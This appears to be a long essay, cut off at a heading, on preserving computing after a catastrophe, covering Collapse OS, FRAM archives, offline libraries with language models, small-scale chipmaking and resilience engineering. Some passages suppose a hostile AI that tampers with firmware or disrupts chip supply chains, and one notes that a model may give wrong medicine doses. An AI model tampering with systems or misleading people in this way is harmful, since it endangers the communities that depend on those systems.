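At Blaustahl's 2,000 characters a page, 64 MB holds about 32,000 pages of plain text. That is ample for medical notes, seed records or the source code of the early bootstrap stages, but too little for many photographs or the compressed source code of the Linux kernel, which takes up more than 100 MB. Cost limits the size. *Inside a ferroelectric RAM chip* gives a price of $3 per megabit for FRAM, so the memory for 64 MB would cost about $1,500, and 100 GB would cost $2.4 million. It prices flash at $15 per gigabit, 200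 times cheaper than FRAM, but one reader suspected that the price was meant to be per terabit, which would make flash 200,000 times cheaper.

A group could keep a large library on ordinary disks and store a hash of every file in FRAM. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for 22,000 software packages, about as many as Guix offers, would need only 0.7 MB. The group could use the hashes to find which copies of a file were intact, but not to repair a decayed or altered one.

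### Collapse OS

The programmer Virgil Dupras wrote Collapse OS for communities whose last modern computer has stopped working. He expects this stage to come decades after the global supply chain fails, and thinks he will probably be dead before anybody needs the system.

Virgil Dupras, who created Collapse OS, cares more about saving electronics than saving computing. He agrees with critics that a simpler society would have little data to process, but it would still need to manage electricity. Discarded appliances contain billions of microcontrollers that could run pumps or control battery chargers. They would first need suitable programs, and loading those usually takes a PC. Collapse OS is meant to let a crude homemade computer load them instead.

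Dupras chose the Z80, an 8-bit processor from the 1970s, mainly because scavengers could use it. Old processors often come in packages with long pins that people can push through holes in a board and solder by hand, while modern chips usually need a custom circuit board. The Z80 also has only about 9,000 transistors, so a primitive factory might one day copy it. Dupras argues that simple machines are easier to repair, not that old chips are tougher than new ones. He thinks two broken Sega Master System game consoles are more likely to make one working machine than two broken laptops are.

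The system's language is Forth, which dates from around 1970 and can fit in a few kilobytes. A Forth program keeps its numbers in a pile called the stack. Typing `5 DUP *` puts 5 on the stack, copies it, and multiplies the two copies to leave 25. The line `: SQUARE DUP * ;` turns the last two steps into a new command called SQUARE. A programmer builds a whole system this way, from small commands to large ones, and only the lowest-level commands depend on the type of processor. Programmers run commands and write new ones at the same prompt, so the machine needs no separate development tools.

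With these commands, a user can edit text, read and write storage, and produce machine code for several kinds of processor. That last ability also allows the system to copy itself:

1. The user writes short drivers for the new machine's keyboard, display and storage.
2. Collapse OS, running on the old machine, translates its own source code and those drivers into machine code for the new machine's processor.
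3. The old machine writes the result to a memory chip or card.
4. The user moves the chip or card to the new machine, which can then make further copies.

#### Could anybody build the first one?

In *Is Collapse OS really a practical proposition?*, Kevin Boone, who programmed Z80 machines in their early days, praises Collapse OS for being self-hosting, meaning that people can maintain the system using the system itself. However, he doubts that survivors could reach that point. Someone who salvages a processor from a cash register would have no keyboard, screen or storage that works with it. The equipment that writes a program into a memory chip normally needs a computer to operate it. Without one, survivors would have to enter the program by hand as hexadecimal digits.

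An 8 KB program has 16,384 hexadecimal digits. Typing two a second would take about two and a quarter hours, and a person who made one mistake per thousand digits would make about 16, any of which might stop the program from working. Boone recalls that people once entered small programs this way and used them to load larger ones, but the larger ones came on punched tape or cards that another computer had made. A reader of *Inside a ferroelectric RAM chip* mentions a 32 KB FRAM chip that can serve as both the working and permanent memory of an 8-bit computer. A builder could load a program into it through switches, without a special programming device, but would be unlikely to find one in scrap.

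Boone also distinguishes old computers from scavenged parts. Collapse OS runs on the TRS-80, the Apple II and the RC2014 (a modern hobby machine), which are all complete designs. Building a TRS-80 from several broken ones is much easier than building a computer from burglar alarms. If one of these machines survived, Boone asks, why wouldn't a Raspberry Pi or a Linux PC? Either could prepare software for a Z80 far more comfortably.

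The two stages solve part of this problem. During the decades when PCs still work, people could use them to program the first memory chips, and each Z80 machine could then help make the next. Dupras says communities with foresight would start immediately, because they would have to adapt the system to local parts and teach it to their children. The plan therefore depends on people doing difficult, unrewarding work while they still have better computers.

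Boone would be convinced if somebody got the system running on a 1980s Z80 machine without using any other working computer. This test is stricter than Dupras's plan requires. A fairer one would allow a PC to make the first machine, then have a small group build a second one from scrap without the PC. This would also test whether the instructions are good enough for people who didn't write them. Dupras admits that the idea might not be feasible, and that the system would be useless if the collapse were too mild or too severe.

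He also wrote Dusk OS, a larger 32-bit relative of Collapse OS for the first stage of a collapse, when people can still find working PCs. It is also written in Forth, but includes a small compiler for a language close to C, so users can adapt some existing programs. After an AI catastrophe, Dusk OS might be useful sooner than Collapse OS, since there could be plenty of PCs that nobody trusts. It wouldn't remove their firmware, though, and an old Z80 has the advantage of having been made long before any hostile AI existed to tamper with it.

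### A computer described on one page

A file is unusable, even on a working computer, without the program that reads it. For example, the numbers 4 0 2 1 in an archive might stand for four white squares followed by two black ones, or for four separate shades of grey, and a reader couldn't tell which from the numbers alone.

Converting files to newer formats, the usual way to keep them readable, fails if nobody does it for half a century. Archivists can also preserve the original program and run it in an emulator, a program that makes a modern computer imitate the original machine. Centauri Dreams describes Olive, a Carnegie Mellon University project that preserves old software this way. The emulator is itself written for today's computers, so in time it will need an emulator too.

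Raymond Lorie of IBM proposed the Universal Virtual Computer as a way to keep old files readable. Archivists design a very simple computer that never has to be built, and write a program in its instructions that decodes the file. They store the program with the file, along with a plain description of the computer. Future readers have to write only one emulator from that description, for whatever machine they have, and it will run every decoder in the archive.

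In *The Cuneiform Tablets of 2015*, Long Tien Nguyen and Alan Kay set out to preserve Smalltalk-72, an early programming system that Kay helped create. They wanted a future programmer to be able to write the emulator needed to run it in an afternoon, and they made the emulator's description short enough to fit on a page. A person could carve or print such a page on almost anything.

The decoder for the four numbers needs very few instructions:

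1. Read a number and remember it as the count.
2. Read the next number and remember it as the colour.
3. Draw one square in that colour.
4. Subtract one from the count. If the count is not yet zero, go back to step 3.
5. If any numbers are left, go back to step 1.

An imaginary computer that can copy a number, subtract, draw a square and jump to another step can do all of this. A modern image format needs thousands of steps, but of the same simple kinds.

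The printed description of the machine must be unambiguous. If it doesn't say whether 7 divided by 2 gives 3 or 4, one reader's emulator will work and another's will produce slightly wrong pictures. Printing a short test program and its correct answer beside the description would let readers catch many such mistakes.

Emulation is also slow. If the emulator needs 50 real instructions for each emulated one, a decoder with 10 million steps takes 500 million instructions. A processor that runs 100 million instructions a second would finish in five seconds, but a Z80 that runs half a million a second would take about 17 minutes. The Z80 can also directly address only 64 KB of memory, which is too little for most pictures. Survivors with nothing better than Collapse OS would therefore be limited mostly to text, and their most important documents should be in a form that needs no decoder.

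### What to store, and on what

Informatics professor Bill Tomlinson, quoted in UC Irvine's *People are building technology that could survive the apocalypse* (2019), expects that choosing what to keep could become an important question if computers grow scarce. He imagines communities dividing up something like Wikipedia and each preserving a part.

The English Wikipedia with its pictures takes up roughly 100 GB. If people split it into 100 pieces and each copy of a piece had an even chance of surviving, they would expect to lose about 12 pieces with three copies of each, and would probably lose none with ten. Those odds assume that the copies fail independently, which is unlikely if all ten are stored in one valley.

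The archives below differ in size and in the equipment they require. The lifetimes for film and paper come from *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, an online essay that its author calls a "shallow dive".

| Archive | Size | Medium and claimed life | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, offline | About 100 GB | Disk or memory card; years to a few decades | A working computer and a reading program |
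| GitHub's Arctic Code Vault | About 21 TB | Film in a Norwegian mine; over 1,000 years | A journey to Svalbard, a scanner and a computer |
| FERRIT-8 with present modules | 64 MB | FRAM; up to 200 years | A computer with a USB port |
| A 500-page printed manual | About 1 MB | Paper; over 500 years in good conditions | Light and the ability to read |

GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, deposited a film copy of its public projects in the Arctic vault in 2020. The copy is also a record of code from before AI systems wrote much of it. It would be valuable to a government rebuilding a software industry, but a village couldn't use it. The film preserves the code but not everything needed to run it, because many programs depend on compilers, libraries and hardware that their authors assumed would be available.

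Paper holds far less than digital storage, but people can read it without a working computer. The text of the English Wikipedia, about five billion words, would fill some 15 million pages, or 30,000 thick books. A printed guide could still explain how to start a computer, repair its power supply and enter the first program by hand. The commented listing of hex0 would take only a few sheets.

More exotic materials last longer but can be impractical. According to the essay, Microsoft's Project Silica stores data in glass that lasts over 10,000 years, but survivors would need advanced equipment to read it. Commenters on the essay suggested engraving metal, though one warned that a millimetre of corrosion, which a thick beam would survive, would destroy lettering a tenth of a millimetre deep.

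Machdyne's Ark is a digital library for offline computers. Such a collection can save people from choosing thousands of documents themselves, but they should still practise using it. A family that has never looked up how to purify water may not find the instructions in an emergency.

### Should the library include a language model?

Some offline libraries now include an AI system that answers questions. Project NOMAD lets users download Wikipedia, maps, courses and AI models while they have a connection, then use them offline. AllArkive combines Wikipedia, repair guides and books with a language model that searches them and cites its sources. Its makers say it can run on a laptop or a Raspberry Pi.

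The case for including a model is that people often don't know what to search for. Someone whose bean leaves have turned yellow between the veins may never have heard of magnesium deficiency. A model can connect the description to the right article, explain it in simpler words and perhaps translate it. A reasonably capable model with 8 billion internal numbers, stored at 4 bits each, needs about 4 GB, a small fraction of the space Wikipedia needs.

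Running a language model is more demanding. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Project Nomad* argued that nobody in such a situation would spend precious battery power on one. A single answer may use little energy. A PC drawing 300 watts for 30 seconds uses 2.5 watt-hours, as much as a 5-watt reader uses in half an hour. But leaving that PC on for a four-hour evening, even at 60 watts, uses 240 watt-hours, which could be most of what a small solar panel collects in a day. A 4 GB model also needs 125 times the memory of Machdyne's Lakritz, so the community would have to keep a much more complex computer working.

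Errors are the more serious objection. A model can give a plausible but wrong dose of a medicine, and an isolated community may have no doctor to notice. Citations help only if people check the cited documents, which they are least likely to do when frightened or in a hurry. After a catastrophe caused by AI, people would also have reason to wonder whether the model was safe, and no way to audit it.

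Another commenter in the same discussion thought a model could be a useful optional extra, which seems right for most groups. The library should have an ordinary index and work fully without the model. The model could run on a separate computer with no network connection and no control over equipment, and the community could delete it without losing any documents. For medicine, electricity and food safety, people should act only on the documents.

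### Should survivors inherit AI research?

The essay on alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, proposes storing that research too. Its author reasons that a nuclear war or pandemic might end advanced technology before anybody builds a superintelligence, and that future generations might then rebuild that technology. The author thinks they would have a better chance of doing so safely if they inherited the research, and suggests sending "alignment backup kits" to people around the world and founding refuges where researchers could farm, fish and continue their work.

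One commenter added that a poor society could continue studying alignment theory for decades while being unable to build powerful AI, which takes far more capital. The same commenter thought a catastrophe of this kind might be one of the few realistic ways for humanity to survive advanced AI. Another asked why anyone who believed this shouldn't be suspected of wanting to cause the catastrophe. Archiving papers doesn't require that belief, and the project would be easier to defend without it.

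Preserving the research also preserves some knowledge of how to build AI. Much of the research describes how people train models and make them more useful, and what goes on inside them. A reader who learned enough to correct a model's behaviour would also learn a good deal about making one. Someone who wants survivors to avoid AI altogether might therefore leave out the whole field.

Leaving knowledge of neural networks out of an archive would probably achieve little. Wikipedia explains them and GitHub's vault contains software for training them, so editors would have to search every document and remove useful mathematics and code along with the dangerous parts. The central ideas are also fairly short. A society able to make billions of advanced chips again would have many capable mathematicians, who could probably rediscover those ideas in much less time than it took to rebuild the factories.

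The timing favours keeping the research. In the first decades after the catastrophe, neither the warnings nor the instructions would make much difference, because nobody would have enough computing power to train a large model. Later, the instructions would save a few years of work, but without the warnings, people might learn of the dangers only from another disaster. If AI had caused the catastrophe, the most useful documents might be the incident reports and a plain account of what went wrong, since the existing alignment research would have failed or gone unused.

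Documents preserve only part of what researchers know. A commenter on the essay argued that existing experts should continue their own work where possible, because newcomers may not be able to learn the experts' intuitions from papers. Boone has the same worry about soldering and programming in assembly language, the human-readable form of machine code. Many people with these skills are now old. No storage medium will keep the skills, so these people would have to teach them to others before they die.

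## Making chips again from a small industrial base

Even people who can solder will eventually run out of processors. Zilog stopped making the Z80 in June 2024, 48 years after launching it, so Collapse OS already depends on a shrinking stock. Virgil Dupras hoped that a primitive factory might eventually copy the chip. Sam Zeloof's work is the best evidence of how hard that would be. In 2018, while still in high school, he made a six-transistor amplifier chip in his family's garage in New Jersey.

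### What a transistor takes

A transistor on a chip works as a switch. Two small regions of the silicon, the source and the drain, contain traces of another element, and current normally cannot cross the gap between them. The gate, a strip of metal or silicon on a thin layer of glass, lies over the gap. A voltage on the gate draws charge to the surface below and lets current through. Zeloof's *Second IC :)* gives his whole recipe for making a chip and shows what each step needs.

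The wafer, a thin disc of silicon, is the hardest part to make from scratch. Smelters get silicon by heating quartz with carbon in an electric furnace, but the result is only 98 or 99% pure. Zeloof's wafers had a resistivity of 1 to 10 ohm-centimetres, or about one deliberately added atom for every 10 to 100 million silicon atoms, and unwanted atoms must be rarer still. To purify the silicon, manufacturers react it with hydrogen chloride, distil the liquid that forms, and turn it back into solid silicon on hot rods. They then melt it at about 1,410 °C in a quartz crucible and slowly pull out a single crystal. Factories already did this in the 1950s, so a small industrial base could use the same method, but it would need a chemical plant and a great deal of electricity.

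The maker next heats the wafer in steam in a tube furnace at around 1,000 °C, which turns its surface into a glass layer of silicon dioxide. Zeloof grew 500 to 800 nanometres of this oxide as general insulation and less than 75 under the gates. A furnace is fairly easy to build, but keeping sodium out is harder because it is in sweat and ordinary glass. Sodium drifts through the oxide and changes the voltage at which the transistor switches. Zeloof cleaned his wafers in strong acids and hydrogen peroxide, and chose a type of transistor that tolerates this contamination better.

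The maker then coats the wafer with photoresist, a liquid that hardens or softens where ultraviolet light hits it. It was the only major chemical that Zeloof had trouble getting. It can cost more than $8,000 a gallon, and suppliers would not ship it to a home. He spent about two weeks trying to make a 1950s Kodak resist based on compounds related to cinnamon, and published his notes as unfinished. A trained chemist with Kodak's patent would probably do better.

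Exposure prints the circuit onto the resist. Early factories pressed a patterned glass mask against the wafer. Invention & Technology's *The Near Impossibility Of Making A Microchip* describes how particles damaged the mask, which then printed the same flaw on every later wafer. The forum thread *The Near Impossibility of Making a Microchip*, which discusses that article, quotes a recollection that masks were useless after ten uses. In 1973 the American company Perkin-Elmer began selling a machine that projected the pattern with mirrors, without touching the wafer, and its masks lasted for at least 100,000 exposures. Brunton (2023), writing for the Dutch machine maker ASML, puts the machine's price at $95,000. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2022), it could print details of 2.5 micrometres (µm), a quarter of the size needed for a 10 µm transistor.

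Zeloof did not use masks. He projected his patterns through an old Nikon microscope using the same kind of device as a digital cinema projector. This is cheap and flexible, but the device contains a modern chip covered in tiny movable mirrors, and no small workshop could make a replacement.

The remaining steps use simpler materials:

1. **Etching:** Acid removes the oxide where the resist has gone. Zeloof got hydrofluoric acid from rust remover. A chemical works could make it from the mineral fluorspar and sulphuric acid, although it causes severe poisoning through the skin.
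2. **Doping:** The maker heats the wafer with a compound of boron or phosphorus, whose atoms spread into the exposed silicon to form the source and drain. Zeloof's boron came from boric acid sold as insect killer.
3. **Metal:** Aluminium evaporates in a vacuum chamber and settles on the wafer as wiring. Zeloof's aluminium had twice the ideal resistance, probably because of leftover oxygen, and it still worked. The vacuum pump is the difficult purchase.
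4. **Testing:** Zeloof touched the contacts with sharp tweezers. A processor needs much more. *A bit of Z80 history* recalls a room of test computers at Mostek, a company that also manufactured the Z80, through which every chip passed. A small workshop could instead run the same program on a new chip and a surviving old one, and compare their outputs.

Factories in the 1970s used all these methods or close equivalents. A workshop would need old techniques that are still documented and a supply of very pure silicon, water, acids and gases.

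### From six transistors to a hundred

The 2018 chip had parts about 175 µm across. Zeloof needed 66 operations and about 12 hours to make a batch, of which up to 80% worked. Hackaday's *The Zeloof Z2 Intergrated Circuit Has 100 Transistors* (August 2021) reports that he had since made a chip with 100 transistors at 10 µm, the scale of Intel's first processor. Its gates were silicon instead of aluminium, which cut the switching voltage from more than 10 volts to 1.1 and made the chip compatible with ordinary modern circuits.

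This progress depended on wafers that Zeloof bought on eBay, at $45 for 25, which a factory had already coated with a 10-nanometre oxide and a layer of silicon. They let him avoid silane, the toxic and explosive gas that is normally used to add silicon gates. Because the factory had sealed the delicate oxide under the silicon, he could also skip the harshest cleaning. He made good transistors without a cleanroom, but he started with material from one of the cleanest industries in the world.

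Zeloof and two friends later started Hacker Fab at Carnegie Mellon University to help other schools build chip workshops from published plans. In 2023 Hacker Fab described a lab of 600 square feet (56 square metres) that cost $70,000. By October 2024 its goal was a workshop costing less than $10,000 that could make chips with 1,000 transistors. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues, 2025) describes how the cost of the exposure machine was cut to $3,000. Other groups are at an earlier stage. The University of Waterloo's group aims to build all its equipment from scratch and finish a 10 µm chip in 24 hours, according to *Waterloo Hacker Fab*. A student club at the University of Illinois projected its first pattern onto a wafer in spring 2025, according to Illinois MicroTech's *HackerFab*. None of these groups has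 announced a working processor.

Zeloof has since gone into business with Jim Keller, a well-known processor designer, and their company, renamed Fab2 in 2026, plans to mass-produce small chip factories. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* reports that the company makes all its own tools, including pumps, valves and vacuum chambers. A region that owned the designs for such tools would have a good start on rebuilding, though it would presumably still have to buy wafers and chemicals.

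### Why a bigger chip is harder

A single speck of dust in the wrong place can ruin a chip, so a chip with more area is more likely to fail. If fatal defects land at random with an average density D per square centimetre, a chip of area A collects A × D of them on average. The chance that it has none, called the yield, is

Y = exp(−A × D)

The Z80 has about 8,500 transistors on 18 square millimetres, and its smallest features are 4 µm wide. With 10 µm features, the chip would be 2.5 times as wide and 2.5 times as long, so its area would be about 1.1 square centimetres. The table gives the share of chips that would work at three defect densities. The figures for a 10 µm chip holding a quarter of the processor apply only if designers can divide the circuit evenly.

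| Chip | Area (cm²) | 1 defect per cm² | 5 per cm² | 20 per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 (about 2,200 transistors, 10 µm) | 0.12 | 89% | 55% | 9% |
| Z80 at 4 µm | 0.18 | 84% | 41% | 3% |
| A quarter of a Z80 at 10 µm | 0.28 | 75% | 24% | 0.4% |
| Whole Z80 at 10 µm | 1.1 | 32% | 0.4% | Practically 0 |

A wafer 50 mm across, the size Zeloof used in 2018, has room for about 12 of the largest chips. At one defect per square centimetre, about four of them would work. At five defects per square centimetre, the workshop would get one working processor from every 23 wafers.

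The chip's area is uncertain. ZeptoBars' *Z80A* (2012) measured a copy of the Z80, probably East German, at 4.95 by 4.72 mm with 5 µm details. Enlarging that copy to 10 µm details gives an area of 0.93 square centimetres and yields of 39% and 0.9% at the first two defect densities. Survivors would probably draw a larger chip. EEJournal reports that Federico Faggin, who laid out most of the Z80 by hand, wrote that he had never seen a denser handmade layout of its kind. If a less skilled designer needed 50% more area, the yield at one defect per square centimetre would fall from 32% to 18%.

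Past chip yields suggest how clean a small factory could be. Chip History Center's *Perkin Elmer* gives yields of 10 to 20%, and often nearly zero, for the early machines that held the mask against or close to the wafer, and about 70% for the 1973 projector. If those chips were the size of a Z80, the formula gives roughly 9 to 13 defects per square centimetre before the projector and 2 after it. At 2 per square centimetre, an enlarged Z80 would yield 11%. That is probably too low, because a 10 µm wire can survive particles that would cut a thinner one. In a common model of dust, the number of particles wider than a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size. The drop in fatal particles would then exactly offset the larger area, and the enlarged chip would yield as well as the original.

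A garage is much dirtier than a chip factory. Zeloof made 15 chips in his, each with 100 transistors and an area of 2.4 square millimetres, and knew that at least one worked fully. One success in 15 implies about 110 fatal defects per square centimetre, roughly a hundred times too many to make a Z80 processor on a single chip. He had not tested every chip, so the true density may be lower. His most common fault, a short circuit into the silicon below, may have come from his fabrication recipe rather than from dust, and a recipe is easier to correct than a building's air is to filter.

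A workshop could waste less silicon on defective chips by splitting the processor into several smaller ones. At five defects per square centimetre, it would use about 4.6 square centimetres of silicon per working Z80 if it made the processor as four separate chips and threw away the bad ones, compared with 312 if it made a single chip. The four chips would need extra contacts and a circuit board, and would run more slowly. The US Navy's F-14 fighter already had a processor divided among several chips in 1970. A processor can be divided much further by soldering it together from simple parts.

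### Design software and the rest of the supply chain

Faggin's work also shows that a simple processor can be designed without modern software. The Computer History Museum holds one of the drawings that the Z80's designers used for checking, 200 times the size of the chip. The layout took about 15 weeks, and Masatoshi Shima then spent several weeks measuring the gaps between the parts with a simple gauge. A community could do the same on paper, but if it copied a real Z80, it would have to watch for six traps that Zilog had hidden in the chip, transistors that behaved differently from how they looked. A Japanese engineer later told Shima that the traps had delayed his company's copy by six months.

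Modern chips depend on a few suppliers. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits, and each one costs $300 million, according to Hacker Fab's slides. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of the software for designing advanced chips, and a few Japanese firms make most of the photoresist. Older kinds of chip also rely on concentrated supplies. Most of the quartz pure enough for silicon crucibles comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where a hurricane stopped the mines in September 2024. A hostile AI or a long network shutdown could interrupt chip production everywhere by disrupting only a few places.

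Some chip factories have made their manufacturing rules public. A process design kit contains the rules and transistor models a designer needs for a particular factory. Linux Pro Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry* describes how companies once showed these kits only to customers who had signed a secrecy agreement. The American manufacturer SkyWater now publishes the kit for its 130-nanometre process. According to SkyWater's *SKY's the Limit with the SKY130 Open-Source PDK*, anyone can download it without signing anything, and a student can get a small design made for $50.

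This is useful to people who want auditable chips while the factory still exists, but it doesn't explain how to build the factory. It describes what SkyWater's machines can produce, and the buyer relies on SkyWater for every wafer and chemical. LibreSilicon, a volunteer project included in *Trustless TEE*, a list of open kits, comes closer because it has also tried to publish a manufacturing process, at 1 µm.

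Access to the factory is fragile too. Efabless, which combined many small customers' designs into shared batches, shut down in early 2025. Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down* reported that one of its batches was waiting for packaging and another was still inside SkyWater's factory. The packaged chips eventually arrived, but a later batch never went into production. Two people from the Efabless business started a replacement, ChipFoundry, which runs a batch only if customers fill at least half of the places. Tiny Tapeout planned quarterly batches for 2026 at whichever of three factories was available. SkyWater agreed in January 2026 to a takeover by the quantum computing company IonQ for about $1.8 billion, according to slides from Tampere University. Copies of the kit will survive whatever the new owner decides, but they are useless without a factory that follows it.

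### How long would rebuilding take?

Estimates are scarce and weak. Collapse OS predicts a gap lasting decades or longer. It argues that electronics advanced quickly because oil was cheap, and that a society without cheap energy could not afford the investment. Dupras gives no calculation, and the argument applies better to billion-dollar factories than to a furnace and a vacuum pump.

The history of chipmaking is a rough guide to how long rebuilding might take. Engineers took about 17 years to get from the first integrated circuits to the Z80, inventing the methods as they went, but they worked in a rich country with a growing market. Survivors would already know how it was done but would have far fewer specialists. East Germany, with about 16 million people and under Western export restrictions, copied the Z80, though it had a state electronics industry and obtained some Western equipment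 despite the restrictions. Zeloof made his first chips in about a year. IEEE Spectrum's *The High School Student Who's Building His Own Integrated Circuits* reports that he worked from old books and patents. He could also order supplies from a working economy.

A region that kept its power grid, some chemical industry and a stock of wafers might make simple processors within ten years. A region that had to purify its own silicon and build the industries that purification depends on might need several decades. Both figures are guesses. The actual time would depend mostly on how many people the region could spare from growing food, which can't be estimated from studies of chip making.

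### Buying the chips now

Buying finished chips before a catastrophe is much cheaper than preparing to make them. Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* describes a Singapore-based service that makes 1,000 copies of a custom chip for $7,000. Ordinary microcontrollers can cost less than a dollar. A town with 1,000 pumps, chargers and radios that replaced each controller every 20 years would use 10,000 chips in two centuries. At $7 each, they would cost $70,000, the same as Hacker Fab's 2023 lab, which could not make a processor. The American company InchFab offers a complete small production line in about 100 square metres for $5 million to $10 million, according to its founder's conference biography at SEMI, an industry association. For $5 million, a town could buy more than 700,000 of the custom chips.

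Most of those custom chips come as bare pieces of silicon, so the town would also need a machine to attach hair-thin wires to them. Zeloof had to test his first chips by hand until somebody gave him such a machine. Packaged chips cost more, but anyone with a soldering iron can use them. Nobody has stored packaged chips for 200 years, so a careful buyer would order several times the number needed and test a sample every few years.

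Wafers are worth storing as well. Zeloof's surplus wafers were 200 mm across, and each had room for roughly 240 of the enlarged Z80s. A $45 box of 25 could yield about 1,900 working processors at one defect per square centimetre, or about 20 at five defects. Photoresist is harder to store, since manufacturers usually guarantee it for only a year or so. A group that stored wafers would still have to learn to make resist, and it could start practising with the Kodak recipe now.

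Stockpiled chips would be harder to check for hidden flaws than chips made in a small workshop. If all 10,000 chips came from one design and one factory, they could all share a flaw, and the owners would need infrared photographs to look for it. A workshop that made transistors 10 µm wide, which are visible under a school microscope, could compare each chip with its drawing before sealing it. This check could still miss flaws, because a transistor can look right and behave wrongly, as Zilog's traps showed.

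## What resilience engineering says about fallback systems

Resilience engineering is the study of how organisations keep working when something unexpected goes wrong. Researchers in the field rarely discuss hostile AI, but they know a good deal about why a fallback, a second way of providing a service, often fails when people need it. For example, a town could store and check every chip it needs and still be unable to run its pumps when the networks go down, because nobody has tried the spare controllers on real pumps or remembers how to switch over. Engineers have seen failures like this in power grids, hospitals, airlines and banks.

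### Returning to normal or surviving change

Resilience engineering took some of its main ideas from ecology. Holling (1973) argued that ecologists should ask less about whether populations return to a steady level and more about whether they persist. In the forests of eastern Canada, outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat fir needles, kill huge numbers of trees every few decades. Neither population settles at a steady level, but both have survived for centuries.

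Holling's *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), published by the National Academy of Engineering, contrasts efficiency with persistence. Engineering resilience means returning quickly to normal service, while ecological resilience means surviving, possibly in a changed form. According to the US Geological Survey, engineering resilience assumes that a system has only one steady state.

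A backup generator provides engineering resilience because it supplies power until the mains returns. Survival computing also needs ecological resilience. After a year without networks, a hospital might have half its former staff and no working scanners. An exact copy of its old booking system would then be less useful than a simple database that the nurses could change themselves.

Holling also warned that tracking two populations from one pair of starting numbers can mislead, because other starting numbers may end in extinction. Drills can mislead in the same way. A drill held on a weekday morning, with charged batteries and every technician present, shows only that people can recover from a good starting point. Another drill could begin with flat batteries and the best technician away.

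In *Four concepts for resilience* (2015), David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, identified four meanings of "resilience" in technical writing. The table lists them, with an example of what each would require of a fallback stack.

| Meaning | What it involves | What a fallback stack would need |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to normal after a shock | Spare parts, clean copies of software and people who can install them |
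| Robustness | Withstanding expected shocks | Shielding, durable parts and several copies of each file |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching to cope with a shock that nobody planned for | Tools that let people write new programs and put machines to new uses |
| Sustained adaptability | Staying able to adapt as conditions change over many years | Open designs, regular training and layers that people can replace separately |

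The Permacomputing wiki has adopted these definitions. Its page *The Four Concepts Of Resilience* contrasts graceful extensibility with graceful degradation, which only limits the damage. An offline encyclopedia limits the damage when the Internet fails. A compiler and people who can use it would also let a community do things nobody had planned.

Improving one kind of resilience can weaken another. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and are harder to replace. Similarly, gluing a Precursor's connectors shut makes the device harder to tamper with but also harder to repair.

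Woods treats resilience as the opposite of brittleness, meaning a sudden collapse when events exceed what a system can handle. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge realise, because staff quietly make up for the gaps. He describes how this ability to adapt can break down, and a community running its own computers could fail in the same ways.

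Problems can build up faster than people can deal with them. If a community's technicians can repair one machine a day and two fail each day, the backlog grows by seven a week. Groups can also work against each other, as when a hospital, a water company and the police all plan to borrow the same generator. Finally, people can stick to a plan after evidence emerges against it. Woods cites the space shuttle Columbia, which was lost after managers under pressure discounted signs that it was operating outside its limits.

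The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel, one of the field's founders, argued that a resilient organisation must be able to respond to events, monitor for signs of trouble, anticipate what might happen later, and learn from what has already happened. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* defines a resilient system as one that can adjust before, during and after a disturbance and so keep performing as required. A box of computers in a cellar can do none of this alone. Somebody has to test the machines, notice which parts are failing, order replacements, and change the instructions when a test goes badly.

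### Tight coupling and tuned systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station and concluded that some systems will have serious accidents however good their safety devices are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators can't foresee, and are so tightly coupled that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Jackson applies this argument to AI, and expects agents that act quickly inside already complex systems to make "normal AI accidents" a permanent feature of the economy.

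Perrow's argument suggests keeping a fallback only loosely connected to the system it replaces. A backup server that copies every change within a second is convenient, but it copies corrupt data just as fast. If someone instead carries a copy to a separate machine each Friday, staff will lose three or four days of records on average in a failure, but they will have up to a week to notice corruption before the next copy.

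The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle showed in 1999 how careful design can create fragility. They imagined a forest in which sparks fall more often in some places than in others. To get the most timber, the owner cuts many firebreaks where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken stands where they are rare. Most fires then stay small. But if the pattern of sparks changes, one spark in an area where they used to be rare can destroy much of the forest. Carlson and Doyle called such systems "robust, yet fragile".

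A community can tune its preparations to past failures in the same way. If it loses power every winter but has never lost the Internet for more than an hour, it will sensibly buy batteries and keep its manuals online, which leaves it without the manuals in a long network shutdown. Protecting against rare events means spending some money on precautions that past records do not justify.

### Measuring what a fallback saves

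Michel Bruneau and colleagues, a group of earthquake researchers, proposed a way to measure the loss in 2003. Let Q(t) be the level of service at time t, as a percentage of normal. If a disaster strikes at time t₀ and service is back to normal at t₁, the loss is

Loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

Ten days without service is a loss of 100 × 10 = 1,000 percent-days. A fallback that provides 20% of normal service cuts the loss to 80 × 10 = 800. If it also halves the length of the outage, the loss falls to 80 × 5 = 400.

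In this example, shortening the outage saves twice as much as the partial service does. A small offline computer might therefore do the most good if repair crews use it. It could store the network's settings, wiring diagrams and passwords, and let engineers message each other while the public waits for normal service to return.

Measuring lost service in percent-days gives every percentage point equal weight, which is often wrong. Two days at zero and ten days at 80% are both a loss of 200 percent-days, but a patient on a ventilator could survive only the second. A payment system working at 20% might handle all food purchases if shops refused other transactions. Planners have to decide which services to keep before they can judge a fallback's value.

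The formula also assumes engineering resilience, because it adds up losses only until service returns to normal. If that never happens, the total keeps growing. Survivors would learn more from comparing the levels of service they could sustain indefinitely.

### Restarting in the right order

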